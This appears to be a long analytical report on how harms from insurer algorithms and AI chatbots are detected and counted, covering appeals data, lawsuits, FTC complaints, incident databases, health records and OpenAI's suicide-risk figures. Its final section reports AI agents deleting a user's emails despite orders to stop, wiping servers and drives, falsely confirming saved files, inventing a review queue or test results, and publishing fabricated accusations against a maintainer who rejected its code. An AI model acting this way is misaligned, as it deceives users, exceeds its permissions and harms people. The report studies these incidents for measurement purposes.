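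| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

If a successful appeal means that the denial was wrong, appeals have a positive predictive value of 81 percent, compared with about 20 percent for malpractice claims in the matched hospital studies and 62 percent in the review of claim files. Patients and doctors who appeal have an easier case to make than people who claim malpractice, because they need to show only that the plan should cover the care, not that anybody was careless or caused an injury.

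The sensitivity of appeals depends on how many of the other 3.6 million denials were wrong, which the appeals data do not show. The next table gives the sensitivity under several assumptions.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 80.7%, as for appealed denials | 11.5% |

Appeals miss most wrong denials if more than about 10 percent of unappealed denials were wrong. That seems likely, since reviewers overturn four in five appealed denials, but it isn't certain, because people choose which denials to appeal. A doctor who knows that a request was weak may not appeal.

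Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires advance approval for only a few services, and the success rate of appeals against its denials varies widely between them. In 2022, people appealed 19.6 percent of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5 percent of denials for certain medical equipment and supplies but won 63.9 percent of those appeals. Since one group's success rate is a poor guide to another's, the success rate for appealed denials is a poor guide to how appeals of the remaining denials would have turned out.

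A successful appeal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer would have been right to refuse at first, but the patient still had to wait for care.

Appeals are also a poor way to compare insurers. Members of CVS Health's plans appealed 19.9 percent of denials, while members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6 percent. If both insurers wrongly denied the same number of requests, CVS could still face about 12 times as many appeals. To compare them fairly, a regulator could ask doctors to review a random sample of each insurer's unappealed denials. If about 10 percent were wrong, a sample of 400 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points.

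### The allegations about nH Predict

The KFF figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, so they don't measure how often an algorithm is wrong. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns a tool called nH Predict. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million earlier patients.

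Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. Lokken's estate is now the lead plaintiff in the AI-denial lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which began in November 2023.

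The plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth set employees a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1 percent of the length nH Predict forecast, and disciplined or fired those who deviated from the forecasts. They also say that employees refused to give patients the tool's reports, calling them proprietary. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage and told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit has no merit.

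If the plaintiffs are right, patients knew that UnitedHealth had refused to pay but did not know that the refusal was based on a forecast. Each appeal would then have looked like a disagreement about one patient. A reviewer could restore that patient's coverage without learning that thousands of other denials had the same cause. Appeals can therefore correct individual decisions without fixing the defect that produced them.

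The plaintiffs' best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, based on their belief that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90 percent of the time. That success rate is the positive predictive value of an appeal, not the tool's error rate, which would also have to include the denials that nobody appealed and the forecasts that led UnitedHealth to approve care. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of all requests for advance approval in 2024, the highest share among the large insurers. Even if all of those denials had been wrong, they would have made up only 12.8 percent of those decisions.

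The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. The appeal rate for Medicare Advantage as a whole is more than 50 times as high, though KFF has no separate figure for nursing home care or for patients assessed with nH Predict. If both of the plaintiffs' numbers were correct, appeals would have reversed 18 of every 10,000 denials and provided no evidence on whether the 9,980 unchallenged denials were justified.

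A low appeal rate can also give an insurer a reason to tolerate wrong denials, because the insurer saves money whenever a patient gives up. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth makes winning an appeal less worthwhile by immediately asking for new medical records so that it can restart the process. If so, the insurer's own conduct would lower the reporting rate, and fewer appeals would be a bad sign.

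The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025, it dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with them (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Those documents might show how closely employees followed the forecasts for patients who never appealed. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

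### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

People who are unhappy with a chatbot have no independent reviewer to appeal to, but Americans can complain to the FTC. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* used a public records request to find that the agency's database, Consumer Sentinel, held about 200 complaints about major AI companies. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users around that time, according to Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'*. Even if all 200 complaints had been about ChatGPT, that would be one for every 3.5 million weekly users.

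Some of the complaints describe problems that an investigator could check, although FedScoop could not verify any of them and warns that some may be unfounded or may blame the wrong company. The evidence needed varies a good deal:

| What the user complained about | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| A paid Claude subscription allowed much less use than advertised | The advertisement and the account's usage records |
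| ChatGPT recalled a user's name and school after the user had deleted its memory | The account's records, or a repeat of the same steps |
| ChatGPT mentioned a joke about sexually assaulting a child while a parent was discussing their own child's death | The user's screenshots and any copy OpenAI kept, since the user deleted the conversation |
| AI systems knowingly broke the user's rules and chose to deceive | The conversation could show the broken rules but probably not the intent |
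| A cryptocurrency service that the user had mistaken for Elon Musk's company xAI | The name of the company that took the money |

The FTC does not respond to each complaint, but it uses complaints to decide what to investigate. Its spokesperson did not say whether it was using any of these complaints to investigate an AI company. Some describe faults that would affect every user. In one complaint published by FedScoop (2025), a user objected that people could not revoke all their shared links to ChatGPT conversations at once, and that OpenAI had not adequately warned them that the shared conversations could be indexed. An investigator with a ChatGPT account could have tested the first claim in a few minutes.

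Other complaints in the database are about OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. One user wrote that afterward they shook uncontrollably and could eat only soup, and that their psychiatrist, who had seen them improve with the model's help, had to adjust their medication. Another complained that its successor, GPT-5, showed less empathy. An analyst who had only these complaints might conclude that OpenAI harmed its users by taking GPT-4o away, but the families suing the company allege that the model was dangerously agreeable. Both may be right, since a person who comes to depend on a chatbot can be hurt by using it and by losing it.

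## News-based incident databases and estimates of total harm

Complaints to a company or an agency usually aren't public, but anyone can search the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, so researchers often use them to study harm caused by AI. Both depend mainly on news articles, so a harm usually has to interest a journalist before either can record it. To find out how much harm the databases miss, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on complaints or news coverage, such as health records or users' conversations with AI.

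### How the databases gather entries

Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each one describes a distinct incident. In 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Just 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of those submissions. Most contributors submit an article because they happened to read it, though some also set up keyword alerts. The contents therefore depend a good deal on what a small group of people reads.

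OECD's monitor relies on software. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model then discards AI-related events that seem to involve neither harm nor danger, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models also classify each article separately, and if most articles about an event get a different label from the event itself, the event takes their label. Finally, the software compares summaries to check whether the event is already in the monitor.

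When Mengesha and colleagues counted, OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. But the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Families usually sue months after a death, so one death can easily produce several entries.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it:

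| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| Distinct individual cases among them | 2 | 1 |
| Matching entries, 2025 | 12 | 77 |
| Distinct individual cases among them | 6 | 3 |

The number of entries in the monitor rose almost tenfold, while the number of distinct cases rose from one to three. The other entries were duplicates or general stories about chatbots and self-harm. News coverage itself is repetitive, and *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found only 36 separate cases in 71 articles.

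General stories also distort estimates of how many people an incident affected. In the AI Incident Database, three of the 12 entries for 2025 described safety tests and three described broad patterns. One of the entries on broad patterns was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms in each entry, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of that statement and one other general entry.

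The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms without requiring proof, and the OECD does not verify the articles it uses for its database. An entry in either database is therefore good evidence that someone made the allegation publicly, but weaker evidence that the allegation is true.

Changes in the mix of entries are also hard to interpret. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. One theme's share can fall only because journalists wrote more about another. The proportional reporting ratio for drugs has the same problem.

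### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in a database. The first two resemble naming and blaming, the first steps towards a dispute. The next table follows two of their examples through all six filters, with some invented details.

| Filter | What has to happen | A driverless car kills a pedestrian | A credit-scoring model marks down certain postcodes |
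|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | Witnesses see the crash | Each applicant sees only their own refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of AI | The car has no driver | Applicants blame their income or the bank |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Police and the company both write reports | The bank keeps the scores, but nobody writes down the pattern |
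| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A regulator investigates and reporters follow | No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist hears of it |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Dozens of English-language outlets cover it | Any report would be in a language few contributors read |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | It clearly does | It would, if it got this far |

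The losses multiply. If half of all harms got past each filter, only 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent, would reach the database.

News-based incident databases are most likely to record harms that are sudden, shocking, new and obviously caused by AI. A harm is also more likely to be recorded if the victim is an individual consumer who speaks English and has the means to complain publicly, and if a regulator already watches the industry. The databases have a moderate chance of recording algorithmic bias that ends up in court and harms found by academic surveys rather than reporters. Governments may suppress reports of terrorism-related incidents. The databases are least likely to record slow, widespread harm to poor people in remote places.

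Many of the entries about chatbots and suicide come from lawsuits, so lawyers' choices also affect what the databases contain. A family that doesn't sue has to make its case public some other way. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a couple who decided not to sue after their daughter's death. The mother, a journalist surnamed Reiley, has told the story herself, and the case might never have become public if she had worked in another profession.

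Which incidents make the news also differs from place to place. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies between countries and with politics. Differences between two countries' entries in an incident database would therefore partly reflect differences in their news coverage.

### Incidents involving children

Researchers can still use the databases to learn what kinds of harm occur. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from OECD's monitor, 141 from the public collection AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two team members coded the type of harm in each incident and the one failure that led to it most directly.

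The most common harm to individual children was to their dignity or identity (475 incidents), usually through sexualised images. Psychological harm, such as compulsive use or self-harm, came second (409 incidents). The failures fell into four groups:

| Most direct failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse, usually malicious | 297 | 22% |
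| Faulty behaviour by the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that companies cannot anticipate most of these harms by testing models alone. Their best example is from Almendralejo, Spain, where students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so age checks or warnings for its users could not have protected them.

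However, the small share of model failures partly reflects how the team defined its categories. It coded the death of Sewell Setzer, whose mother sued Character.AI, as a failure of product design, because the chatbot's human manner encouraged him to rely on it too much. Another team might have coded it as a model failure because of what the chatbot wrote. The coders also agreed only moderately about failures, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

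The ranking of harms reflects what gets reported. Jiao and colleagues point out that a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot seldom makes a good news story, unlike a school scandal over fake images. Every account in their collection comes from a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from a child. Although the team removed duplicates, it warns that the databases may record related events separately. That matters because 86 percent of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor.

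### Incidents and company filings

If companies disclosed their own incidents, researchers would depend less on the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies do. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from the same three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk and checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, they had a company's filings from before and after the incident.

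In half of these cases (950), the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in the next filing. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes and false information, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent.

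Mentioning a type of risk is much easier than admitting to an incident. A company that warns investors that its AI may produce errors counts as having disclosed a matching risk for every later error, even one it never noticed. The share of incidents with no matching risk fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in early 2026, but this may only mean that companies wrote broader warnings after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. Companies that had already disclosed the type of risk usually left the passage unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms.

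A stricter test counts only incidents that the company reported itself, which were 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7 percent, a rate as low as that of malpractice claims. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because the SEC's rules protect investors and a single incident seldom matters to the finances of a company like Alphabet.

The study also cannot show how many incidents companies disclosed but the news missed, because it started from the databases. It excludes privately owned companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

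### Psychiatric records in Denmark

A patient may tell a psychiatrist about a chatbot without ever filing a complaint, so *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* looked for harm in psychiatric records from the Central Denmark Region. The records contained about 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested at their request. Two of the researchers then read the 181 matching notes, which concerned 126 patients.

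They judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 used them for practical tasks.

Thirty-eight patients out of 53,974 is 0.07 percent, but this is not the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or "the AI". In Aarhus University's *New research*, lead researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard says the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to growing awareness among staff.

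Some of the 38 patients may not have been harmed. The researchers counted cases in which a chatbot was the object of a delusion, but a patient with delusions about ChatGPT might otherwise have had delusions about the television. The notes cannot show how any patient would have done without a chatbot, and the researchers say they have not proved a causal link.

The Danish researchers could find only harm that a patient had mentioned and a staff member had written down, whereas the New York malpractice reviewers looked for signs of injury in whole records. The Danish search doesn't require a complaint, but someone still has to notice the harm, attribute it to its cause and record it.

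OECD's monitor then listed the study as an incident. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), says that chatbot use has "directly led" to worse mental health and suicides, which the study does not claim. Anyone who counts entries would also count these 38 patients as one event, just as the monitor counts a single death.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, reviewed health records at a large American medical centre to estimate how common psychosis linked to chatbots is. Like the Danish team, they depended on what staff had recorded. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) instead analysed 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. These reports describe what happened in more detail, but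 they come from people who wanted to report harm, so the study treats them as an early warning, not a measure of how common the harm is.

Record reviews would be more useful if clinicians' notes covered chatbot use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, suggests that clinicians ask which chatbots patients use, how often and for what. If staff asked every patient and recorded the answers, researchers could at least compare the health of heavy chatbot users with that of other patients.

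### OpenAI's figures on suicidal users

OpenAI can look for signs of danger in the conversations themselves. In October 2025, it estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mengesha and colleagues put the number of weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. At that size, 0.15 percent would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

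These people are at risk, and the 0.15 percent figure helps to measure their exposure to ChatGPT, but it does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them. Many would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, and some may have received good advice.

The estimate is also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges, because small errors can change it substantially when a problem is rare. If the software that looks for these conversations wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of all users, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15 percent unless OpenAI corrected for them. The software also misses some people who are in danger, and OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to miss fewer of them.

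If 0.15 percent of users are in crisis in any given week, the share affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15 percent, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8 percent, if they are different people each week.

OpenAI also had mental health experts compare its models' answers to difficult conversations about suicide. They found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about which answers were desirable. In automated tests of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 percent, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

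### Estimating harmful replies about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate the number of American conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. No database records this number.

The researchers started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 percent of these users were American. To include other chatbots, the researchers divided the number of American users by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75 to 60 percent. For January 2024, this gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million Americans. They assumed that 0.15 percent of these people had a relevant conversation each week, added up the weekly numbers, and multiplied the total by the share of replies that were harmful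 or inadequate.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans using chatbots each week | 34 million in January | 243 million in December |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Assumed share with a harmful or inadequate reply | 60% | 60% until July, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |
| Conversations with such a reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Average share for the year | 60% | 33% |

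Harm therefore rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell to about 55% of its 2024 level. If the estimate is right, chatbots became safer per conversation, but more people received bad replies because many more people were using them.

The estimate depends on a long chain of assumptions:

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|
| The 0.15 percent that OpenAI reported in October 2025 applies to both years | OpenAI expects the figure to change with its methods and its users |
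| Users of other chatbots, and Americans in particular, are like ChatGPT users in general | Services that offer invented characters are popular with teenagers |
| Shares of web traffic match shares of users | People also use chatbots through apps |
| The number of users grew steadily between the known dates | Growth may have come in bursts |
| Each person at risk has one relevant conversation a week | Some have several, and a long conversation may count in more than one week |
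| Everyone used the default model | Some users could choose another |
| Chatbots fail as often in ordinary conversations as in OpenAI's tests | OpenAI designed the tests to be unusually hard |

Some of these errors would affect the totals but not the trend. If chatbots failed only a tenth as often in real conversations as in the tests, there would have been 240,000 bad conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but harm per exposure would still have fallen to 0.55. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust the direction of change more than the totals.

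The trend is less certain where the assumptions change over time. The estimate keeps the share of bad replies at 60 percent for 19 months and then lowers it when GPT-5 arrives, so the whole improvement is based on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The expert comparison suggests a smaller improvement. If the share had fallen by 52 percent from August 2025, instead of by two-thirds and then further, there would have been about 5 million bad replies in 2025, and harm per exposure would have fallen by about 30 percent instead of 45 percent.

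To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the true amount of harm could plausibly be half or twice their estimate, and they used a smaller margin for exposure. Their simulation gave a 59 percent chance that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell, and a 10 percent chance that both rose. In the remaining 32 percent of runs, at least one change was too small to classify.

### Why the gap is not a reporting rate

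The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while an estimated 2.4 million and 4 million conversations in those years included a bad reply. These figures count different things, so dividing one by the other does not show that the database captures about one harm in a million. The entries about individuals concern suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts that became public, while the estimate covers all conversations with a bad reply, most of which probably did not end in an injury. A person who dies may also have had many such conversations with a chatbot beforehand.

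Calculating a reporting rate requires the total number of deaths to which a chatbot contributed, and none of these sources provides it. If one bad conversation in 100,000 contributed to a death, there would have been 40 such deaths in 2025, and a database with six of them would have a reporting rate of 15 percent. If the figure were one in 10,000, there would have been 400 deaths and the reporting rate would be 1.5 percent.

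The comparison shows that the database is a poor guide to growth, because its entries rose sixfold while the estimated number of bad conversations rose 1.7-fold. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports cannot measure harm this private, and that researchers need surveys and company data instead.

### Incidents compared with use

A second attempt to adjust for exposure covers AI in general. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures of incidents into one index and measures of use into another. The incident index includes entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and reports by OpenAI and Anthropic about content or accounts they had acted against. The use index includes the number of users and business spending on model access. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the use index rose 19-fold, so incidents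 per unit of use fell by about 80 percent.

The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and the report argues that AI agents are insurable, so the company has an interest in the result. But the report describes the weaknesses of its index in detail. The ratio fell in nearly every version when the researchers left out one or two data sources.

That check cannot detect an error shared by all the sources. A fivefold fall in the reporting rate would look the same as a fivefold improvement in safety. Such a fall is conceivable, because a chatbot's mistake that made the news in 2023 might not be newsworthy in 2025. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown.

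A comparison within one company gives a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's reports and actions against content grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so reports and actions fell by only about 12 percent relative to messages. The comparison covers only one year, and a company that spends more on looking for violations will find more of them. Still, it shows how much the estimate depends on which incidents and which kind of use an analyst counts.

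### Matching conversations to health records

To measure the sensitivity of complaints about chatbots, researchers would need a matched study like those of malpractice claims. Each of the existing sources has part of the necessary information:

| Source | Conversations | Health outcomes | Complaints or claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | Yes | No | No |
| Danish psychiatric records | Only what staff wrote down | Yes | No |
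| Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations | Yes | Only what users mentioned | Only ratings, in a separate sample |
| Incident databases | Excerpts in the news or court filings | Only for reported cases | Often, but not for people who stayed silent |

A matched study would start with a sample of users, including those who never complained. With the users' consent or another legal basis, researchers would link each person's conversations to their health records. They would then look for the same people in complaints to the company, reports to regulators, lawsuits and incident databases. A chatbot account may contain only an email address or a nickname, so linking would be harder than it was for hospital patients.

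One group of reviewers should judge the conversations without knowing what happened to the user, and a separate group should judge the health records without seeing the conversations. Neither group should know who had complained.

An injury that follows a bad reply does not prove that the reply caused it. Researchers would need to compare users who received bad replies with people who had similar thoughts but received better ones. They could also compare people who used a chatbot just before a company changed its model with people who used it just after. This comparison is useful because users do not choose the date of an update.

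The study would have to be very large or carefully designed. In Utah and Colorado, reviewers needed 14,700 records to find 161 patients with negligent injuries. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 user in 10,000 each year, researchers would need about 1.6 million users to find as many. They could reduce that number by sampling mostly from users whose conversations software had flagged as risky, adding a random sample of everyone else, and weighting the results to represent all users. But if only 2.5 percent of harmed users complained, 161 harmed users would file about four complaints, so the estimated reporting rate would be as imprecise as the one for malpractice claims.

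Requiring consent would introduce another bias, because people who feel ashamed of their conversations may refuse to share them and those who have died cannot agree. The Danish researchers could read psychiatric records without asking each patient because the authorities had waived that requirement, but they would still have needed OpenAI or the patients to supply the conversations.

Hospitals could start smaller by asking every patient they treat after a suicide attempt or a first episode of psychosis whether they had been using a chatbot, and inviting those who had to share their conversations. If reviewers found harmful replies in 100 cases, researchers could ask how many of those patients or their families had complained to anyone. This would give a first estimate of the reporting rate for some of the most serious cases. The study would miss people who died or never went to hospital,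 and it could not show how often chatbots harm their users.

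## How misaligned behaviour has come to light

Misaligned behaviour often injures nobody, so it may leave no trace in health records. Someone has to notice that an AI system disobeyed an instruction or deceived a person. The person who notices may be the user, a stranger or an employee of the developer, which affects whether a complaint reaches anyone who can act on it.

### Screenshots posted on X

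People who catch an AI system misbehaving sometimes post a screenshot. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched X for such posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

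A post matched the search if it mentioned AI, used words that suggested deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts but was instructed to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including any text in the images, and scored each post's evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers counted posts that scored 5 or more as credible and merged those about the same event.

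| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts kept after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts judged credible | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

Merging posts about the same event made a large difference, because 112 of the 895 credible posts concerned a single event. An agent with access to a user's inbox had deleted or archived hundreds of emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

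Most of the incidents only just qualified:

| Score | What the evidence shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An ordinary mistake is the less likely explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of limited behaviour, such as one unexpected action | 152 |
| 7 | Behaviour that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
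| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious scheming | 0 |

The scoring model's instructions also required a score of 0 for any post without a transcript. A post by a user who lost a folder of photographs and took no screenshot would therefore not count, just as a family without a saved conversation has little evidence to show a lawyer.

### How reliable the scores are

To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' combined ratings, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The 0.77 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers tried nine models on the same 52 posts and kept the best.

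The check shows that the model ranks posts sensibly, but not how many of the 895 credible posts were false alarms. The researchers picked the 52 posts to include clear examples, whereas only about 1 in 200 of the screened posts passed the threshold. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in 400 screened posts, it would produce about 460 false alarms, half of the total, and 52 posts are too few to detect an error rate that small.

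Even a real transcript may not show why an AI did something. In one post, an AI admitted it had invented the results of a trading test "to sound authoritative". That may have been the reason, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might also confess to a motive an angry user suggests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly warn that the reasoning some models display before they answer doesn't always reflect how they reached the answer.

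The most damaging cases were also the hardest to classify. One coding agent destroyed a company's servers and database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Another wiped an entire drive after its user asked it to clear a cache. Both agents were misaligned, since no user wanted either result, but they may have misunderstood their instructions rather than schemed. The drive's owner can complain in either case, but an investigator needs the agent's full log to find out whether it concealed anything.

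### Why the number of incidents rose

The number of incidents grew much faster than the number of posts about the subject:

| | October 12 to November 12, 2025 | February 9 to March 12, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts kept after screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The increase is too large to be due to chance. A general rise in complaints about AI cannot explain it either, because the number of incidents per screened post almost tripled. Other explanations remain, and the researchers do not claim to have ruled them out.

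The simplest explanation for the rise in reported incidents is that people gave AI agents more to do. OpenClaw, free software for running agents, appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models for agents during the study. Unlike a chatbot, which can only write a bad answer, an agent with access to an inbox can delete every email in it. The study has no figures on how many tasks agents carried out, so it can't give a rate of misbehaviour. If agents did three times as much work and their users became 1.6 times as likely to post about a problem, the number of reported incidents would rise 4.8-fold even if agents behaved exactly as before.

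The users may have changed too. Programmers were probably among the first to run agents, and they are likely to recognise a disobeyed instruction and to have the log. Comparing incidents with screened posts doesn't correct for this, because a growing share of the people posting may have been good at documenting what happened. Publicity could have had the same effect. One of the best-known incidents, an agent's attack on a software developer, took place in February, at the start of the final month.

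The scoring is a less likely explanation, because one model scored all the posts and so did not become more lenient over time. However, 516 incidents scored exactly at the threshold, so slightly better screenshots could push many more posts over it. A similar rise among the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more would be firmer evidence.

The study is therefore good evidence that people on X reported many more encounters with misbehaving agents, but weak evidence that each agent became more likely to misbehave. Companies could settle that question by publishing how many tasks their agents perform.

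The posts also miss behaviour that users can't see. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model whose displayed reasoning differed from its real reasoning, perhaps because such cases are too subtle to notice. They also found no model that deliberately underperformed, and suggest that this behaviour is specific to test settings. They did find many deceptions that users eventually discovered. Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved some files, and the user learned otherwise only when the data were gone. Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, reportedly spent months describing a nonexistent review queue for a user's edits. In both cases, the user expected something that never appeared, whereas someone who receives invented figures and never checks them has no reason to post about them.

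### The attack on a matplotlib developer

The only incident to score 8 had a victim who could document it himself. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that programmers download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change meant to make some of the code faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal within 40 minutes, according to *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Moth. The project requires every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code.

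Within hours, the agent published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that the post contained several fabricated allegations and that Shambaugh described the incident in two posts of his own.

Few victims of an AI system are in a better position to complain than Shambaugh was. The proposal, the rejection and the attack were all public, and the attack named him. He knew why he had rejected the code, so he could see at once that the accusations were false. He also had an audience that understood what an agent was.

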